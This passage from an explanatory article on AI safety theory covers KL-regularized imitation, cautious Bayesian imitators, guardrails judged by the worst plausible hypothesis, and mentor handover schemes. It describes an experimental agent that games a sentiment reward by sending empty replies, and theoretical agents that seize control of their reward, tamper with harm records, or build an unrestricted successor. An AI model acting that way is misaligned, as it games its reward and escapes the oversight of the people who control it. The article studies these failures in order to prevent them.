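- the length of a program for a number that tells the search for a plan when to stop
- a constant d, for the code that carries out the search

The theorem as printed divides this sum by log 2, which would give a limit of 29 nats for 20 bits and natural logarithms. The inequality in the proof gives a tighter limit of 13.9 nats.

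Twenty bits is only an illustration. Cohen and colleagues call d small but do not calculate it, and a program that plans well in the real world could be much longer. But the limit covers the agent's whole lifetime, so even if the switch took 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats in total, or 0.0007 nats per action over a million actions.

Training the imitator on more demonstrations hardly helps. The extra data rule out switches at events that have already happened, but the agent can imitate the demonstrator without penalty and wait for a new event. Some new events always have short descriptions, such as the billionth time step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest future event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

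The danger in this argument comes from an agent that searches for high rewards and can deliberately choose a rare behaviour. The exact forecast is not badly wrong, and if the imitator acted on its own, a switch with a weight of one in a million would almost never determine its behaviour. The theorem shows only that the penalty permits the agent's plan, which is harmful if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, near-maximal reward requires unsafe actions, such as taking control of the reward.

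### A language model that learned to say nothing

To test parts of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. The language model Mixtral-8x7B wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. After each student reply, a second model scored how positive it sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation, and its design kept it from exceeding that budget on average.

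With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student's replies were then empty too, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty replies, after which Mixtral assigned a high probability to more of them and the penalty almost disappeared. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for more replies and so increased its reward. With a budget of 10 nats, it moved towards silence too, but less completely.

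GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and chose the better one and the more complex or unpredictable one.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base, 88.7% | Base, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base, 84.7% | Base, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat, 82.3% | 10-nat, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues also doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budget. Silence became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about the same with 10, even though the average penalty per token had halved. They conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

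They also argue that the agent's behaviour was further from that of humans than from Mixtral's. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a 10-nat budget roughly corresponds to behaviour that the base model shows once in 22,000 conversations. They guess that real teachers stay silent less often than that, but they did not measure it.

The experiment supports the claim that a small budget is enough for a lasting switch to simple behaviour. It does not show that the best plans are simple, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly.

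A real network also only approximates the mixture, and an approximation that is good on average can be poor in rare situations. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, construct an example in which a network's total KL divergence from the mixture is just 0.001 bits. After a history to which the mixture gives a probability of 2^(−20), the network could still replace its next 1,048 predictions with coin flips. In a world where that history is certain, all 1,048 predictions would be affected, although the extra squared error from approximation, averaged over the prior, is at most 0.0007. The 13.9-nat limit therefore need not hold for a trained network, which might give the odd behaviour either more or less probability than the mixture does. Li and Teng suggest training on more tasks that are rare but important, which tightens their guarantee for those tasks.

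### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose instead using a more cautious imitator, from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), as the base policy. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns to it. If one hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30% and another gives each 50%, the imitator takes the first action 50% of the time and the second 30% of the time. The remaining 20% of the time, it asks the demonstrator what to do.

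If the true hypothesis has prior weight w and α is less than δw, it stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. While it is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, so an action the demonstrator would never take gets probability zero, which makes its penalty infinite.

The 20-bit switch now makes the imitator cautious. For a true hypothesis with a long program, α has to be tiny, so once that hypothesis has most of the posterior, its switching variant is in the set too. When E happens, the variant assigns zero probability to every action except u, and the true hypothesis assigns zero to u. The lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns is therefore zero for every action, so the imitator asks for help. The demonstrator's answer then eliminates the variant.

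Requests to the demonstrator become rarer over time, because the sum of the cubes of their probabilities is finite. But a demonstrator must remain available, and the method may prevent the agent from finding good strategies that no person would try. Nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of hypotheses, but they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

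### Judging harm by the worst plausible hypothesis

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a guardrail that blocks an agent's harmful actions. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing harm under a hypothesis with 95% posterior probability, and a 90% chance under another with 5%. The posterior predictive probability of harm is about 5.5%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the action if it used this average, but block it if it used the worst plausible hypothesis.

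The researchers prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest chance given by any hypothesis in the set. The data need not be independent, and the guarantee covers every action at every step. (For independent data, a simpler bound eventually holds using a single cautious hypothesis, but the theorem does not give the amount of data required.)

The most important assumption is that the list of hypotheses is countable and includes the true one with positive prior weight. If the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior can settle on the closest wrong one, as it did with the coins, and the bound no longer applies to the real risk. A user also needs accurate posterior probabilities, a definition of harm, and a lower limit on the true hypothesis's prior weight in order to choose α.

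Even then, the data may not distinguish actual harm from recorded harm. As long as the recording works, a hypothesis about actual harm and one about recorded harm make the same predictions, so their relative odds never change. If α is small enough, the cautious set probably includes both. An agent could therefore avoid tampering with the records, provided the true hypothesis counts tampering as harm.

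Bengio and colleagues tested how a guardrail's caution affects reward and deaths in a game with ten possible actions. The average reward for each action depended on a hidden list of ten binary digits, so there were 1,024 hypotheses, with equal prior weight. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. With δ at 5%, the guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005. At low values of α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. At high values, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail based on the ordinary posterior predictive.

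The 20-bit switch helps explain the excess caution. Some hypotheses match all the data so far but predict harm after the next new event, and no amount of earlier data can rule them out. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate which actions are harmless.

### Later work on the same guarantees

The guardrail is part of a wider programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals, using a Bayesian posterior that favours simple theories consistent with the data. A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. But it defines danger relative to the exact posterior, not the real world. It accepts that this posterior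 can be wrong because of a bad prior, misspecification or too little data, and it excludes harm from such honest mistakes. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a new situation in which the posterior is misleading.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, instead use the uncertainty in a universal prior to decide when an agent should hand control to a trusted mentor. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −L. After a new event, some hypotheses predict a reward of −L from then on. If these hypotheses have total probability p, the agent's expected average reward is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. When this average falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over. For p = 2^(−20), an L of about 2.1 million guarantees the handover.

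With a large enough L, the agent's own planning never triggers a given simple event before a mentor has. The number of safety handovers is also finite on average, but the proven upper limit is about 145 billion steps with this L, a discount factor of 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The actual number could be far smaller.

The agent is uncomputable, and it is cautious about beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. It may be unable to achieve a result that no mentor can achieve. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restriction, and that a mentor who took over later might be unable to stop the successor.
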